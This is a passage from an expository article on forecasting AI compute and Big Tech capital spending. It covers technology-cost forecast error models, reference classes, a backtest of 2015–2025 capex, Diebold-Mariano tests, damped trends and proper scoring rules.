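where v is independent noise and θ is the share that carries over. With θ = 0.63 for every technology, predicted and observed errors agreed at nearly all horizons, and the pooled errors followed the t distribution closely enough to pass a statistical test. The model's predictions remained somewhat low one and two years ahead, just inside the margin of chance. Those are the horizons at which people most often forecast compute.

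Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors, so the agreement is less impressive than if they had fixed the value in advance. Estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, and the error distribution failed the test with that value. Many of the series record yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year is enough to produce a calculated θ of about 0.27. Annual capex is a twelve-month total, so its changes would be correlated for the same reason. The rest of the gap up to 0.63 may come from changes in growth rates during the sample, which the model does not include.

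Doubling the mean squared error widens an interval by a factor of about 1.4 in log terms. In the capex example with m = 5, this raises the one-year factor from 1.6 to 1.9 and the three-year factor from 2.5 to 3.7. There is no comparable test for m = 3, since Farmer and Lafond did not go below m = 4. At m = 3, the t distribution has two degrees of freedom and therefore infinite variance, so the mean squared error has no finite expected value. The 90% interval still exists, but only theory supports its width.

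The number of forecasts also overstates the evidence, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data and long series produce many more forecasts than short ones. A single 79-year series on American milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts (our calculation). To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated data sets of the same shape and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. They report that giving each technology equal weight gave similar results.

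Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran a similar test on forecasts from experience curves, which assume that each doubling of cumulative production lowers unit cost by the same percentage. They derived an error formula for these forecasts and tested it on 51 of the same 53 technologies, again with m = 5. This time they set the carry-over to 0.19, the average of the estimates from individual series, and the errors were compatible with the model. This is a stricter procedure than choosing the value to fit the errors. When they tried to choose it that way, the results pointed to about 0.4 but were inconsistent. They also found that the t distribution is only a rough approximation when m is small.

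The experience curve predicted costs only slightly better than a plain time trend. Cumulative production in these industries had grown so smoothly that knowing it added little to knowing the date. The comparison also favored the experience curve, because Lafond and colleagues gave it each technology's actual future production. Their results therefore measure how accurate cost forecasts are when future production is known. They also reused nearly the same data as the earlier study, so their results don't independently confirm it.

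### From falling costs to rising budgets

Some of this evidence applies fairly directly to compute, because performance per dollar is the inverse of a unit cost and the 53 technologies include transistors, memory chips and hard drives. But spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute in log terms, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, and neither study tested forecasts of spending or of quantities.

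Farmer and Lafond looked briefly at production and concluded that it seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. In one of their examples, nuclear power, a forecast made in 1980 from production alone would have been far more optimistic than one made today. The closest parallel to data centres in this literature may be the deployment of wind and solar power. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that these series are often very short and that growth depends partly on government policy. A few people can change a subsidy or a capex budget in one meeting, but they can't change the cost of making a chip that way, because it depends on solving thousands of engineering problems.

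Budgets are also easier to predict than costs, partly because companies announce them. According to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned in February to spend about $650 billion in 2026, up from $359 billion. By the formula with m = 3, the 90% interval for all five companies in 2026 would run from about $390 billion to $1.5 trillion. Anyone who had read the companies' guidance could have given a narrower range. Companies do revise their guidance. According to the industry guide *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, every company it covers raised or held its figure during the year, and Meta had raised its range from $115–135 billion to $130–145 billion by July. But the midpoint of Meta's range rose by only 10%. For the coming year, a forecast should start from the announced budgets and allow for how far companies have departed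 from them in the past. The formula becomes useful for forecasts two or three years ahead, for which most companies have announced nothing.

At those horizons the top of the interval looks too high. With m = 3, it works out to about $9 trillion of capex a year by 2028. Epoch AI points out that if capex continues on trend, the five companies' free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) will fall to zero or below. They could still borrow or issue shares, but only if lenders and investors agreed. The cost data contain no similar constraint. A forecaster can reasonably lower the upper end for this reason, provided they say so and don't treat the lower end as equally implausible.

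Axios also reports that the four companies together spent $31 billion a decade earlier, which implies average growth of about 1.3x a year. Three years at that rate would multiply capex by 2.2. This is inside both three-year intervals in the example, but near the bottom of the one based on five changes. An interval that excluded it would be hard to defend, because a return to the companies' long-run average growth would not be extreme.

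Farmer and Lafond's sample selection makes their results even harder to apply to compute. They kept only technologies that improved significantly over the complete data series, including the years they were trying to predict in their hindcasts. A technology whose costs fell for five years and then stopped falling could therefore be excluded, along with the large forecast errors it would have produced. The 13 excluded technologies include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. Removing half of the remaining technologies at random left the results about the same, but that does not show how including the excluded ones would have changed them. Someone forecasting compute today cannot make the same selection, because they don't yet know whether the growth will last.

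### Borrowing from other series

The usual remedy for short data is pooling, which means estimating some parts of a model from many series together. Farmer and Lafond estimated drift and volatility separately for each technology. They pooled the carry-over θ, which cannot be determined from a few years of data. They also pooled the errors, after dividing each one by its expected size. This let them test the model on many series that were each too short to test it alone.

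Volatility can also be pooled across series. For AI series it is the most valuable quantity to pool, because much of the forecast's width at m = 3 comes from not knowing it. If ten independent series with three changes each had the same volatility, pooling them would give an estimate with 20 degrees of freedom instead of 2. The three-year factor in the example would then fall from 4.2 to 2.3. Pooling cannot remove the drift error in this way unless the series also share a growth rate.

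Pooling several series helps only if they are independent and similar enough to pool. Chip sales, capex and data-centre capacity are poor candidates because all three depend on Nvidia. Forecasts can also err in the same direction across a whole sector. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of energy costs with the values observed in 2019. Statistical models did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. When errors all fall on the same side, ten series provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

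Series with very different growth rates may not belong together either. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the faster costs fell, the more volatile they were, and a straight line accounted for 87% of the variation in volatility. The milk series improved by about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, with a volatility of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this relationship and suggested that faster progress might involve more risk or amplify fluctuations. The finding is a good reason not to borrow a low volatility from a slow-moving industry. It doesn't give a volatility for compute, because the line describes costs and training compute has a drift of 1.61, almost twice that of DNA sequencing, the fastest series in the sample.

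A reference class is a group of past cases used to judge a new one. For capex, quantities that grew about as fast as capex has may be a better reference class than falling costs. Lafond and colleagues list the growth and volatility of production for each of their technologies, and production of four of them grew at least 1.7x a year (calculated from the listed growth figures).

| Technology | Years of data | Growth of production per year | Volatility of production |
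|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 1.8x | 0.16 |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 1.8x | 0.31 |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | 1.9x | 0.25 |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 2.0x | 0.82 |

Transistors and DRAM kept up this average for nearly four decades, so growth of 1.7x a year does not by itself suggest that a trend must soon end. The volatility estimated from the table depends heavily on laser diodes. Averaging the variances of the other three gives a volatility of 0.25, and including laser diodes raises it to 0.46. If we treat these values as known in the capex example with m = 3, the three-year factors are 2.7 and 6.5 (arithmetic).

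Leaving laser diodes out after seeing the 0.82 would be fitting the reference class to the answer, even though there are respectable arguments for excluding them, such as the short series. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues list this kind of data selection among the common faults of technology forecasting, along with overfitting and ad hoc assumptions. A fair reference class follows a rule that is written before anyone looks at the outcomes and that admits cases that later failed. Even the full table does not meet the second condition. Lafond and colleagues took their series from published work on experience curves and warn of a strong sample bias. All four products became huge successes, and a product whose sales doubled for three years before collapsing would probably not have been included.

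Investment booms would be a less favorable reference class. S&P Global (2026) describes a cycle in which companies keep investing until the next project no longer earns its financing cost, and then investment falls for a time. If AI capex belongs to this class, fast growth makes a later fall more likely, an effect that a random walk with constant drift leaves out. The choice between these classes affects the lower end of the interval more than any refinement of the formula does, and three or four years of capex data are not enough to settle it.

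It is hard to find a reference class for training compute. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), the podcast's host asked Sevilla, of Epoch AI, whether any other large input to the economy had grown 4–5x a year, and Sevilla could not think of a real example. One alternative is to forecast spending and performance per dollar separately, using the hardware cost series for the latter, and add the logarithms of the two forecasts. If the errors in the log forecasts are independent, their variances also add. In Epoch AI's chip data, however, performance per dollar improved faster in 2025 while spending growth slowed. If the two usually offset each other, adding the variances makes the interval too wide, but two years are too few to estimate the correlation.

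## Backtesting a growth trend on a few years of data

Forecasters who can't agree on a reference class can at least check how trend forecasts of AI spending would have done in the past. In a backtest, they pick an earlier date (the forecast origin), make a forecast using only the data from before it, and compare the forecast with the outcome. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies. The procedure is the same for a single series of about ten years, but it produces only a handful of forecast errors, and they are not independent.

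### Moving the origin forward

Forecasters usually repeat the test from several dates, a method they call rolling-origin evaluation. For a yearly growth trend it works like this:

1. Choose a window, which is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate growth.
2. Go to the first year with a full window behind it, and average the changes in the window to get the drift.
3. Forecast the logarithm of the series by adding the drift once for one year ahead, twice for two years ahead, and so on.
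4. Record each error as the logarithm of the outcome minus the logarithm of the forecast.
5. Move the origin forward a year and repeat until no outcomes are left.

Measuring errors in natural logarithms makes them comparable. A forecast of twice the outcome and a forecast of half the outcome both miss by 0.69. A miss in 2019 also counts as much as a miss by the same percentage in 2025, when budgets were five times as large.

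The window can have a fixed length, dropping the oldest change whenever it adds a new one, or it can expand to keep every change. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) recommends expanding windows for short series because they use all the available history. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that most practitioners also prefer expanding windows. A fixed window, however, adapts faster when the growth rate changes. The purpose of the forecast should determine the horizon. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, advises making each test period as long as the forecasts people will use.

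A short series yields few errors. Suppose it has eight yearly values, and so seven changes, and the window is three changes. The first possible origin is year 4, which gives four errors, for years 5 to 8. Year 5 gives three, year 6 gives two and year 7 gives one. That makes ten errors, but only four are for one year ahead, with three for two years, two for three years and one for four. In general, n values and a window of m changes leave k = n − m − 1 one-year errors and k(k + 1)/2 errors over all horizons. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of years, so it can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. *Forecasting* warns that rolling-origin methods may not be applicable at all when data are scarce.

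### Capex of four companies since 2015

Capex is the best AI series for a backtest because listed companies have reported it for years. In the table below, the figures through 2024 come from Finboard's *Alphabet Inc.GOOGL* and its cash-flow tables for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The 2025 figures come from edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*, Finspry's *Amazon.com Cash Flow Statement Analysis*, Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* and, for Microsoft, Finboard. The totals and growth factors are calculated from these figures.

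| Year | Alphabet ($bn) | Amazon ($bn) | Meta ($bn) | Microsoft ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 23.0 | |
| 2016 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 29.8 | 1.30 |
| 2017 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 40.0 | 1.34 |
| 2018 | 25.1 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 64.1 | 1.60 |
| 2019 | 23.5 | 16.9 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 69.4 | 1.08 |
| 2020 | 22.3 | 40.1 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 93.0 | 1.34 |
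| 2021 | 24.6 | 61.1 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 124.9 | 1.34 |
| 2022 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 23.9 | 150.4 | 1.20 |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 52.7 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 140.4 | 0.93 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 37.3 | 44.5 | 217.3 | 1.55 |
| 2025 | 91.4 | 131.8 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 357.5 | 1.65 |

These figures are cash purchases of property and equipment, and they exclude equipment acquired through finance leases. They include spending unrelated to AI, especially Amazon's warehouses and most of what the companies bought before 2023. Amazon's figures for 2015 and 2016 may be net of incentives from suppliers and governments, which would slightly exaggerate growth in 2017. The *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release* implies that Amazon's 2025 purchases were $128.3 billion after subtracting incentives and sales of equipment, which is consistent with the $131.8 billion in the table.

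Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so each of its annual figures includes six months of the previous calendar year. OpenCapital's *Microsoft MSFT Cash Flow Statement* gives $83.1 billion for calendar 2025, far more than the fiscal-year figure. But using calendar years for Microsoft in both 2024 and 2025 leaves the combined growth factor for 2025 at 1.65 (arithmetic), because the switch raises both years' totals by about the same proportion.

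Over the ten years, total capex grew almost sixteenfold, or 1.32x a year. The yearly changes had a volatility of 0.18.

### Four methods, thirteen errors each

A trend forecast needs something to beat. An average error of 20% would be excellent for a series that triples every year and embarrassing for one that barely moves, so forecasters compare their methods with simple benchmarks. This backtest uses a window of three changes and compares four methods:

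- The trend forecast assumes that growth continues at the average rate of the last three years.
- The no-growth forecast repeats the latest value.
- The repeated-growth forecast assumes that growth continues at last year's rate.
- The damped trend starts from the same three-year average but lets growth fade. It multiplies the drift by 0.8 for the first year ahead, by 0.8² = 0.64 for the second, and so on. The factor 0.8 is a round number, not an estimate from these data.

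At the end of 2018, for example, capex had risen from $23.0 billion to $64.1 billion in three years, or 1.41x a year. The trend forecast for 2019 was therefore $90.3 billion. The companies spent $69.4 billion, so the error is ln(69.4/90.3) = −0.26.

With eleven yearly values, the procedure gives each method seven one-year errors and six two-year errors. The next two tables show all of them (arithmetic). A positive error means the companies spent more than forecast.

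| One year ahead: year forecast | Trend | No growth | Repeated growth | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −0.26 | +0.08 | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| 2020 | +0.01 | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| 2021 | +0.01 | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| 2022 | −0.04 | +0.19 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| 2023 | −0.33 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| 2024 | +0.30 | +0.44 | +0.51 | +0.33 |
| 2025 | +0.31 | +0.50 | +0.06 | +0.35 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
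| Root mean squared error | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Mean absolute error relative to no growth | 0.68 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

| Two years ahead: year forecast | Trend | No growth | Repeated growth | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.31 | +0.37 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| 2021 | +0.02 | +0.59 | +0.43 | +0.18 |
| 2022 | −0.08 | +0.48 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| 2023 | −0.33 | +0.12 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
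| 2024 | −0.15 | +0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2025 | +0.66 | +0.94 | +1.07 | +0.74 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Mean absolute error relative to no growth | 0.54 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

The trend forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 one year ahead. It beat a no-growth forecast both one and two years ahead, as expected for a series that grew in nine years out of ten. The damped trend did about as well one year ahead and somewhat better two years ahead. Repeating last year's growth did badly two years ahead because it counted anything unusual about the latest year twice. At the end of 2023, this method extended that year's decline and forecast $122 billion for 2025, about a third of what the companies spent.

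The last line of each table is a relative error measure, the method's average error divided by the benchmark's. For forecasts one year ahead, the trend does slightly better than the damped trend on absolute errors and slightly worse on squared errors, which penalise large misses more. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) concludes that every measure proposed so far can break down for some kinds of series. When two measures rank the methods differently, as here, the difference between the methods is probably too small to matter.

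The one-year trend forecasts for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were all within 4% of the outcome. Anyone who ran this backtest at the end of 2022 might have concluded that capex was easy to predict. The next three errors were all about 0.3 in size, the first in one direction and the other two in the opposite direction.

With σ = 0.18, the formula from the previous section predicts root mean squared errors of σ√(1 + 1/3) = 0.20 one year ahead and σ√(2 + 4/3) = 0.32 two years ahead. The observed errors, 0.23 and 0.33, are close. But the ten changes used to estimate σ include all seven that the backtest uses as outcomes, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if σ had been fixed in advance.

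Company guidance would have been a harder benchmark to beat. In early 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta told investors to expect capital spending of about $105 billion, $75 billion and $60–65 billion for the year, according to the blog Platformonomics' yearly review, *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). They spent a combined 23% more, by the totals in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which gives a log error of 0.21. The three-year trend for the same companies had a calculated log error of 0.36. Guidance can be wrong even very late in the year. In October 2024, Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, but it had spent $83.9 billion by the end of December.

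### Overlapping errors and the Diebold-Mariano test

The thirteen errors for each method are not independent. The two-year error for 2020 includes the shocks of 2019 and 2020, and the one for 2021 includes those of 2020 and 2021. If the drift were known exactly and yearly shocks were independent, neighbouring two-year errors would have a correlation of 0.5. The variance factor used earlier for dependent data is then 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the six two-year errors carry about as much information as three independent ones. The two-year errors also cover the same years as the one-year errors.

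*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that for ideal forecasts k years ahead, errors k or more years apart are independent, so the errors of ideal one-year forecasts would be uncorrelated. A forecast from three yearly changes is not ideal, because each shock affects the next three estimates of the drift. The 2023 dip made the forecast for that year too high, then stayed in the window and pulled the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 down, so much of the error across the three years comes from a single event.

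Economists often compare two methods with a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. For each forecast, take the difference in squared error between the two methods:

d = (error of method 1)² − (error of method 2)²

If the methods are equally accurate, d should average zero. The test divides the average by its standard error, which includes a correction for overlap. With n forecasts made h years ahead,

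DM = d̄ / √([γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ₍h₋₁₎)] / n)

where d̄ is the average difference, γ₀ is its variance across forecasts and γ₁ is the covariance between values one year apart. For one-year forecasts only γ₀ remains. For two-year forecasts γ₁ enters as well.

In large samples DM follows a normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In small samples such values turn up too often by chance. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold therefore suggested in 1997 multiplying the statistic by

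√([n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n)

and, as *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) does for forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, comparing the result with a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The correction matters in the capex backtest, which compares the trend with a forecast of no growth. One year ahead, it shrinks the DM statistic from −1.29 to −1.20, with a p-value of 0.28. Two years ahead, the uncorrected statistic is −2.85, which gives a p-value of 0.004 on the normal distribution. Most people would call that strong evidence. The correction shrinks the statistic to −2.12, and the p-value rises to 0.09 on a t distribution with five degrees of freedom (arithmetic).

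Even a standard error of 0.09 is probably too small. Overlap usually makes neighbouring differences more alike, which raises their covariance, γ₁, and widens the standard error. The estimate of γ₁ from these six values was negative and narrowed the standard error instead, but five neighbouring pairs are too few to estimate a covariance reliably.

Simulations show that the test can produce too many false positives even with far more data. *ForeComp* (2026) ran 5,000 simulated comparisons with 75 forecasts and with 1,000. In one of its two simulation designs, errors in the false-positive rate were concentrated in the smaller sample. One common version of the test rejected equal accuracy in 11–12% of cases when it should have done so in 5%. Versions with wider critical values, which allow for uncertainty in the standard error, stayed close to 5%. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional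 Expected Accuracy?* (2020) also found too many rejections in samples of 100 to 1,000. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares inflation forecasts, calls its 204–208 observations modest and applies the small-sample correction.

With seven forecasts, a test can detect only very large differences in accuracy. If the trend's average advantage over the no-growth forecast and the scatter around that average stayed the same, it would take about 22 one-year errors to reach significance at the 5% level (arithmetic). At one new error a year, that would happen around 2040. Distinguishing the trend from the damped trend would take much longer, because the corrected test statistic comparing their one-year-ahead forecasts is only 0.2. The backtest therefore gives a rough idea of how large the errors can be, but not enough evidence to choose between the better methods.

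### How a backtest can flatter a trend

Even a large backtest can make a trend look better than it would have been in use, often because it uses today's figures for past years. Forecasters at the time had an earlier version, which economists call a data vintage. To measure the effect, *Forecasting in the Fog* runs each model on the original and the revised figures and tests whether the errors differ. For capex, revisions seem to be a minor problem. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2021) put the 2020 spending of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at almost $97 billion, and the 2022 edition gave the same number.

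Later revisions to the data are a serious problem for backtests on chip sales, as Epoch AI's first estimate for Trainium2 showed. A backtest that starts from the number Amazon later disclosed gives the forecaster information that nobody outside the company had at the time. The only full remedy is to save a dated copy of the data whenever anyone makes a forecast. Where no old copies exist, an analyst can add random errors of a realistic size to the past values and see how much worse the forecasts become.

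Changing the definition of capex can affect measured growth more than any revision. The combined capex of Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew 32% in 2020 by Platformonomics' figures and 43% by the cash figures in the table above. Platformonomics includes finance leases in its recent totals and uses calendar years for Microsoft, which probably explains most of the gap. Either definition is defensible, but the forecaster has to choose one before making the forecast.

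Information about the outcome can also enter through the choice of method. If the capex test starts with the forecast for 2021 instead of 2019, the mean absolute errors for windows of one to five years are 0.19, 0.24, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.20. The one-year window, which is the repeated-growth method, now has the lowest error by a narrow margin, although it did clearly worse than the three-year trend in the longer test. Choosing a window length by its errors can therefore be a way of fitting the past. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* adds that smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it leaks later values into earlier forecasts. An analyst can avoid most of this by writing down the window, horizons, error measure and benchmarks before calculating any errors, repeating all the processing at each origin, and reporting every variant tried. Holding back the last few years for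 a final test is standard advice, but with yearly data that may leave one or two outcomes.

Nobody would be backtesting these four companies' capex if it had not grown so much. Platformonomics followed Amazon, Google and Microsoft for years and added Meta to its yearly totals only in its review of 2024, because AI was driving capex growth and Meta had joined the top tier. It says it follows these four because no other company comes close to their spending. Adding Meta makes little difference, since average growth from 2015 to 2025 is 1.30x a year without it and 1.32x with it (arithmetic). But all four were selected for their high spending. A few years earlier they only just ranked among the world's ten biggest spenders on capex, so a forecaster looking for investment booms in 2015 might have picked other companies. A fairer test would apply a rule at each forecast origin, such as taking the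 four technology companies that spent most in the previous year, and would keep following them even if their spending later collapsed. Farmer and Lafond's sample of technologies has the same selection problem.

The 2015–2025 series contains one downturn, a 7% fall in 2023, when Amazon cut its capex by 17% and Meta by 13%. Epoch AI's fit for five companies leaves out most of that downturn. Epoch AI has quarterly data from the start of 2022 but fits the trend only from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, and estimates growth of 72% a year with a 90% interval of 66–78%. The fit describes the boom reasonably well but would be useless for a backtest, because budgets only rose in that period and any forecast of continued growth would get the direction right, even if it got the rate wrong.

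The best remedy is to include earlier cycles, or busts from other industries, even if they are imperfect matches. An easier one is to alter the data and see whether the result changes. If capex had fallen by a third in 2025 instead of rising by 65%, the trend's root mean squared error one year ahead would have been 0.30, and the no-growth forecast's would have been 0.29. That one year would have reversed their ranking on squared errors in a seven-year test (arithmetic).

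### Simple methods and damped trends

One series isn't enough to show which method is best, so it makes sense to use evidence from forecasting contests that covered thousands. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have organised the best-known ones, the M competitions, since the early 1980s. In the first, with 1,001 series, and the third, with 3,003, complex statistical methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones. The results of the fourth, in 2018, were more mixed. Its winner combined exponential smoothing (a simple method that gives recent data more weight) with a neural network, but the entries that used only machine learning did worse than a plain average of simple methods.

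The winning model was trained on many of the contest's 100,000 series at once. A forecaster with eleven yearly capex values can't do that without finding many comparable series, and a complex model fitted to those values alone would mostly fit noise. In the capex backtest, the small change from a three-year to an expanding window reduces the mean absolute error only from 0.18 to 0.17.

Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced the damped trend in 1985 because straight-line trends tended to overshoot at longer horizons, and it has since become a standard benchmark. The obvious reason it works is that fast growth often slows down. But damping can help even if growth never slows, because an estimate from a few years is noisy. Suppose the true drift μ is constant and a forecaster multiplies the estimated drift by a factor c. The expected squared error in the drift is

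(1 − c)²μ² + c²σ²/m,

and it is smallest when

c = μ² / (μ² + σ²/m).

With a window of three changes and the capex series' average drift and volatility (μ = 0.27, σ = 0.18), c works out to 0.88. Cutting the estimated drift by 12% would therefore improve the forecast on average, even though growth is, by assumption, not slowing. With ten changes, the best cut is only about 4%. Since nobody knows μ and σ in advance, these numbers are only a guide to the size of the adjustment.

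The contest results may not carry over to AI. Most of the contest series were ordinary business and economic data, which probably grew much more slowly than AI budgets, so a damping factor that suits them may be wrong for a boom. The damped trend did worse than the undamped one in the one-year capex forecasts for 2024 and 2025 because growth was speeding up.

The choice of damping factor has little effect one year ahead but a large effect over longer horizons. Starting from growth of 1.7x a year, factors of 0.8 and 0.9 give growth of 1.5x and 1.6x in the first year. Over three years, they give total growth of 2.8x and 3.6x, compared with 4.9x for the undamped trend. Capex eventually levels off at 8 times its starting value with a factor of 0.8, and at nearly 120 times with 0.9. A forecaster can't determine which of these levels is more realistic from a backtest with six two-year errors.

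## Scoring a growth forecast and judging its calibration

If old data can't settle how much to damp a trend, forecasters can choose a damping factor by judgement, record the growth it implies for next year and see who comes closest. They have to agree beforehand on what they are predicting and how to score it. Otherwise, a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong, and a forecaster who was right by luck looks the same as one who had good reasons to be confident.

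### What a scorable forecast contains

A scorable forecast specifies the quantity, the source of the figure, the date to read it, a rule for revisions and a probability distribution.

Choosing the quantity to score takes the most care. Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Sawalka, in *How Will Oracle's Heavy AI Spending Shape the Stock's Cash Flow Trend?*, puts Microsoft's purchases of property and equipment at $39.4 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The larger figure also includes finance leases and equipment that Microsoft has not yet paid for. Purchases doubled over the year, but the broader measure grew only about 1.3x, an estimate calculated from Platformonomics' growth figures for Microsoft's rivals and for the group.

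A definition can also change while a forecast is running. In April 2026, Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion in the calendar year. By July it had lowered the figure to $175 billion, which *Over $700 Billion for 2026* attributes to an accounting change. Microsoft had extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) also reports. A lease that covers most of a building's life counts as a finance lease, so assuming a longer life turns some finance leases into operating leases, which capex figures usually leave out. A forecaster should therefore state whether to use the figures as filed or adjust them for such changes.

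A forecast's date matters because later forecasts are easier. In January, guidance for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft totaled a little over $640 billion, by Platformonomics' count. By the end of April the total could pass $700 billion, according to *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (Goldman, 2026), and in July it was $720–745 billion. Someone who forecast $730 billion in August could use half a year of results.

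Analysts can only estimate chip sales and training compute, so a forecast of either also has to specify which edition of the estimate will be used for scoring and what happens if nobody publishes one.

A single growth factor gives the centre of a forecast but not its spread. A forecaster who writes "1.7x" might be shocked by 1.6x or unsurprised by 1.0x, and readers can't tell which. The centre is also ambiguous, because it could be a median or a mean. If the natural logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed, the mean is 3% above the median when the standard deviation is 0.25 and 13% above when it is 0.5.

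Forecasts of multi-year totals don't give even a central estimate for any single year. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that analysts expect Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend another $5.3 trillion on capex by 2030. If that covers 2026 to 2030, spending could reach the total by growing steadily at 1.3x a year, or by jumping to $800 billion in 2026 and then averaging about $1.1 trillion a year for four years.

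A complete capex forecast might read: "Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle's combined capex for 2026 has a lognormal distribution with a median of $770 billion and a spread of 0.25. Capex means cash purchases of property and equipment plus new finance leases, as filed by 31 March 2027, ignoring later restatements." Lognormal means that the logarithm of the total follows a normal distribution, and the spread is the standard deviation of that logarithm.

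### Four scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

The Brier score applies to a yes-or-no event, such as capex passing a threshold:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the rule rewards high probabilities for events that happen and low ones for events that don't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and states p expects a score of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

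Charles Fitzgerald writes in Platformonomics that a trillion dollars of capex by the four largest spenders in 2027 "seems likely", barring some serious "pacing" of the AI market. This forecast can't be scored because it gives no probability. If "likely" meant 70%, it would score 0.09 if the spending reached a trillion dollars and 0.49 if it didn't.

A threshold also discards information, since $600 billion and $999 billion miss the trillion equally. The logarithmic score uses the full distribution:

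log score = ln f(y)

where f is the forecast's probability density and y is the outcome. Higher is better. The rule rewards density placed exactly where the outcome falls and takes no account of how the rest was spread. It is harsh on overconfidence, because a forecaster who gave the outcome a density of zero scores minus infinity. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

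−ln(σ√(2π)) − (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term rewards a narrow distribution and the second penalises a miss, more heavily the narrower the distribution was.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also gives credit for near misses:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be x or less, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at or above the outcome y and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. A lower score is better, and placing probability closer to the outcome lowers the score. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

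The interval score suits forecasters who state only a range from l to u. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside).

Lower scores are better, and narrow ranges that contain the outcome score lowest. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as twenty units of width.

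### Why the scale should be logarithmic

Measuring errors in dollars gives unequal scores to equal percentage mistakes, as the backtest of past capex showed. It also gives unequal scores to outcomes that are equally likely under a probability forecast. Under a lognormal forecast with a median of $770 billion, an outcome of 1.5 times the median is as likely as one of the median divided by 1.5, but the first is a miss of $385 billion and the second a miss of $257 billion.

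The CRPS and the interval score depend on whether the scale is dollars or logarithms, so the forecast should specify which. Switching from logarithms to dollars changes every forecaster's log score by the same amount. The Brier score doesn't change, because passing $750 billion is the same event on either scale. A logarithmic scale doesn't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as free cash flow, so those forecasts have to be scored in dollars.

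### Three forecasts of capex in 2026

Isabel Juniewicz published the extrapolation of $770 billion for the five companies' 2026 capex on 26 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of data insights. Dividing it by the trend's growth factor of 1.7 implies a 2025 total of about $453 billion. Epoch AI noted that companies and analysts expected slower growth.

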